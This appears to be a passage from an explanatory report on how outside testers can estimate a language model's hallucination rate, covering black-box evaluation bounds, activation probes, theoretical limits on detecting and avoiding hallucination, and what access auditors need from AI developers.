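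The detector's size seems to matter more for checking facts than it did for checking documents. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models judged one another's answers to trivia questions. The detector's size affected the results more than whether it had written the answer itself, and small detectors generally did worse on answers from stronger models. A likely reason is that larger models have learned more of the facts they need to check.

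That is a problem for anyone testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are stronger than any of the open readers in these studies. The transfer results for factuality errors also come from open models reading other open models, so they may overstate how well the method works on the leading closed ones. An outsider can find out by having people grade a few hundred of the closed model's answers and checking how well the reader's scores separate true answers from false ones.

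## What output-only testing can miss: a proof

A few hundred graded answers give a fair estimate of a hallucination rate only if the test prompts resemble the ones people will send. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proved a limit on how accurate the estimate can be when the prompts differ. The theorem applies to a tester who draws prompts at random from a test set, sees only the outputs, and has no sample of prompts from real use.

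### The mismatch bound

Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test but a larger share $\delta$ of real use, and the model's hallucination rate is higher by $L$ on these prompts than on others. The tester draws $m$ test prompts and uses the answers to produce an estimate $\hat{R}$ of the hallucination rate in real use, $R$. Whatever method the tester uses,

$$\max_{\text{models}} \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{R} - R| \;\geq\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

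The left side is the average error over many repetitions of the test, for whichever of two possible models the method handles worse.

For example, suppose 20% of an insurer's questions will be about shipping law, but only one in 10,000 prompts in a general test set is. The model could be either A or B, which both hallucinate on 5% of prompts about other topics. On shipping law, A still hallucinates on 5% of prompts, but B hallucinates on 55%. Both models would therefore have a rate of about 5% on the test set, but on the insurer's questions the rate would be 5% for A and 15% for B.

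The proof idea takes four steps:

1. A random sample of 1,000 test prompts has a 90.5% chance of containing no question about shipping law.
2. When that happens, A and B answer in the same way, so the answers can't show which model the tester has.
3. The tester's estimate must then be the same for both. An estimate of 5% is right for A and 10 points too low for B, while 10% is 5 points off for each. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least 10 points.
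4. For at least one of the models, the average error in these cases is therefore 5 points or more. Multiplying by 90.5% gives about 4.5 points overall.

With the same numbers, Srivastava's formula gives about 2.3 points. It is half as large because, in the published proof, an error counts only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two rates. Dividing by 2 instead of 4 would also be valid.

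The usual confidence interval does not reveal this problem. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are hallucinations, the 95% interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%. That range is fair for the test set, but it is far below the 15% that the insurer would get from B.

More prompts help slowly:

| Test prompts | Expected number on shipping law | Chance of none | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 2.3 points |
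| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.1 points |

A lower bound near zero doesn't mean the estimate is good. Even 30,000 prompts would include only about three questions on shipping law, too few to distinguish a hallucination rate of 55% from one of 30%. The theorem assumes that the two models never give the same output on the rare prompts, so a single rare prompt would reveal which model the tester has. The bound holds without this assumption, and real testers can't rely on it, since B answers 45% of these questions without a hallucination.

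### How far the bound applies

Srivastava points out that the proof constructs worst-case models and doesn't show that typical models behave this way. A and B are identical on everything except shipping law, which is unlikely for two real models. A model that is bad at shipping law would probably also be somewhat worse at insurance contracts or other maritime questions, and a tester could notice that. The theorem shows that a good score on general prompts can't rule out a high hallucination rate for one firm, but not how often this happens.

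The mismatch disappears if the insurer tests the model on a random sample of its own questions. The rare prompts then make up 20% of the test, as they do in real use, and a test of 20 prompts has about a 1% chance of including none of them. Sampling error remains, so a test of model B on 1,000 of these questions would give 15%, plus or minus about 2.2 points.

If the insurer can't share its questions, the tester can write 200 on shipping law and 200 on other subjects, then weight the two hallucination rates by 20% and 80%. For B, the weighted rate has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, provided the tester's questions resemble the real ones. Those 400 prompts are far more useful to the insurer than 30,000 random ones from the general test set. But the tester has to know that shipping law matters. Users often run into behaviour that controlled tests miss, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems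 in the Wild* (2026) observes, so the insurer's staff may be the first to find the topics worth testing.

A developer that tests on its own user traffic can estimate its model's average hallucination rate across all users, but the rate for one firm may still differ a lot from that average. If one conversation in 10,000 across the service is about shipping law, the developer's figure is no better for the insurer than the general test's.

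Testers can also search for prompts that are more likely to cause failures. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used an open model to define a distribution of prompts, then moved step by step towards prompts that caused more severe behaviour while tracking their probability. They tested the method on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, and it estimated the probability of severe resource consumption with as few as 200 evaluations. Doing the same for hallucination would require a reliable grader at every step. The estimated probability would also apply to the method's own prompt distribution, which may be very different from the insurer's.

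### Would internal access solve it?

Srivastava also has a more favourable result for testers who can see a model's internals. It assumes a probe that reads the activations and recognises the troublesome kind of prompt. The probe's quality is $\gamma$, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. To estimate the hallucination rate in use to within $t$, with a probability of failure of at most $\eta$, the stated requirement is

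$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2 t^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

The tester needs about 62,000 prompts from real use and the same number from the test, assuming 90% sensitivity and specificity, an error of at most 5 points and a 5% risk of failure.

But a tester who has prompts from real use can get the same guarantee without a probe, by grading the model's answers to about 740 of them. This follows from the same inequality that underlies the formula. The formula is conservative, so a probe might need far fewer than 62,000 prompts in practice, and it would also reduce the grading. Still, the probe user's main advantage over the tester in the first theorem is having a sample of real use.

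The proof behind this result also has a mistake in the step that corrects for the probe's errors. For model B on the insurer's prompts, the published correction gives a hallucination rate of about 10.5% instead of 15%, however many prompts the tester uses. Solving the underlying equations correctly fixes this. The proof also wrongly treats every test prompt as informative about the rare kind, although 62,000 general prompts would contain only about six on shipping law.

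In this example, the probe also isn't needed to find the relevant prompts, since anyone can see that a question is about shipping law. A probe would be more useful if the model hallucinated on some questions for reasons nobody could tell from the wording.

### Why a detector needs examples of false statements

The insurer can fix the mismatch by testing on its own questions, but someone still has to decide which answers are false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector trained only on true statements could learn to do this.

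In the proof, each possible state of the world is a set of true statements. The detector is given the list of possible worlds but not which one is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model can produce a given statement. After some finite time, it must settle on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

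Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements as examples can learn to identify hallucinations exactly when a learner could work out from the same statements which possible world is real. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that working this out is often impossible.

The paper's example is the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, with each set standing for a possible world. The smallest number that ever appears identifies the set, so this case is easy, although the paper presents it as impossible. A better example is an endless list of statements that are either all true or all true except one. Suppose the model can produce every statement on the list, so it hallucinates only if one of them is false.

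If all the statements are true, a successful detector must eventually settle on "no hallucination". There must then be some finite run of true statements after which no further statements from the list would change its verdict. Otherwise, someone could arrange the statements so that its verdict kept changing forever. Suppose that one statement outside that run is false. The detector will receive all the others, so it will still settle on "no hallucination", which is now wrong.

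Detection becomes possible when the detector receives false statements labelled as false. It checks whether the model can produce each one. If the model hallucinates at all, the detector will eventually receive a statement that exposes it, and it will never raise a false alarm about a model that doesn't hallucinate. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for any list of possible worlds.

Detectors such as semantic entropy could still work despite the impossibility result. They only have to rank false answers above true ones more often than chance, whereas the theorem requires a verdict that is eventually always right. The theorem also treats a model that makes a single false statement the same as one that is wrong half the time. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the share of hallucinations is above some threshold.

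Other assumptions make the detector's task easier than a real tester's. The detector has unlimited time and computing power, and it can find out for certain whether the model would ever produce a given statement, which a real tester can't establish from a finite number of replies. Detection is still impossible in many cases because the detector lacks information about the world, rather than about the model. Access to a closed model's weights wouldn't supply that information, but an answer key or human-graded answers would, at least for the questions they cover.

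Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) add hallucination rates to a similar framework in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, though they study generating statements rather than detecting false ones. They note that a model can have a low hallucination rate per answer even if most of its distinct answers are false. For example, if a model gives the same true answer 95 times and five different false answers once each, only 5% of its answers are hallucinations, but five of its six distinct answers are false.

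### A minimum rate that outsiders can't calculate

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum hallucination rate for some models. An outsider cannot use this minimum to predict a model's rate without testing the model, because calculating the minimum requires the training data. The argument about birthdays that appear only once comes from their theorem.

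The proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as who had what for lunch on a given day. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 reports of lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. A classic statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses that share, 50%, as the probability that the next report will describe a lunch that hasn't come up before.

A calibrated model gives lunches it never saw in training about the same total probability as they have in real text, which here is about half. About half of the lunches it describes will therefore be unseen ones. The model can't distinguish the unseen lunches that really happened from those that didn't, and there are vastly more possible lunches than real ones, so nearly all of the unseen lunches it describes will be false.

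With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts mentioned exactly once divided by the number of training documents, $n$. The last two terms are often negligible. With a million possible falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, they subtract about 0.7 percentage points in total.

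The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document has at most one fact, that the world doesn't change and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala chose this simple setting to show that hallucination can arise even from perfect data, but they concede that some features of real text might lower the minimum hallucination rate. They also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of single mentions, so a much higher minimum isn't possible in general.

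The theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, since most article titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The theorem also doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

Simulations with simple word-prediction models support the basic relationship. According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of single mentions went from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration rose too, so a rate of only 50% doesn't contradict the theorem. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and sometimes halved their hallucination rate.

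Commercial models can avoid the minimum in the same way, because their later training often makes them less calibrated and can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the versions before this later training. If 20% of facts of some kind appear only once in the training data and the finished model's miscalibration is also 20 points, the minimum hallucination rate is zero.

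Kalai and colleagues describe an easy way for an auditor to estimate a related kind of miscalibration. The auditor compares how often the model gives a probability above a threshold to text in two samples, one from the training text and one from the model's own output. An outsider testing Claude or GPT-6 Astra has neither the training text nor the probabilities, so they can't use this method or count the facts that appear only once in the training text. They can still measure the finished model's hallucination rate on particular questions, which is more useful to a customer than a theoretical minimum for a version that isn't sold.

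### Do auditors need more than outputs?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have access to a model's internals and to "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

One of its main arguments is that output tests can show that failures exist but not that they don't, because nobody can try every input. This holds for an auditor who wants to know whether a model could ever recommend a fatal dose of a drug. But estimating a hallucination rate only requires a random sample. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 of a firm's questions, chosen at random, the firm can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such questions is below about 0.3%. That could still mean 3,000 errors in a million questions, but many buyers would find the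 limit useful.

Casper and colleagues also warn that the choice of inputs can bias the results, and that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying problem. The mismatch bound makes the first warning precise. Keeping the questions secret helps with the second problem, although a closed model's developer can see any question sent to its servers.

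Their case for internals is strongest for behaviour that depends on what a model represents, such as changing its answers to suit a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such tailoring than a list of conversations in which nothing went wrong. There's no equally good test for hallucination, because the activations can't establish whether a statement about the world is true. Probes trained on open models help identify individual false answers, but an auditor still needs graded answers to train and check them.

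Outside-the-box information is probably more useful than the weights for measuring a hallucination rate. With the training data, a tester could check whether test questions had leaked and count how many facts appear only once. The tester would also learn from deployment details which settings customers use, and a sample of real prompts would remove the mismatch between test questions and real use.

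Getting any of this still depends largely on the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors often have only API access, at the developer's discretion. It treats timely API access as the minimum assessors need, preferably with adjustable settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that request limits can prevent testers from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later in 2026 go further but cover only a handful of organisations.

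Security is a reasonable objection to sharing weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or having them work on site under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Releasing user conversations could also expose private information, but a company could avoid much of this risk by publishing only the percentage of its traffic on each topic. Outsiders could then write and grade their own questions and weight the results by those percentages.
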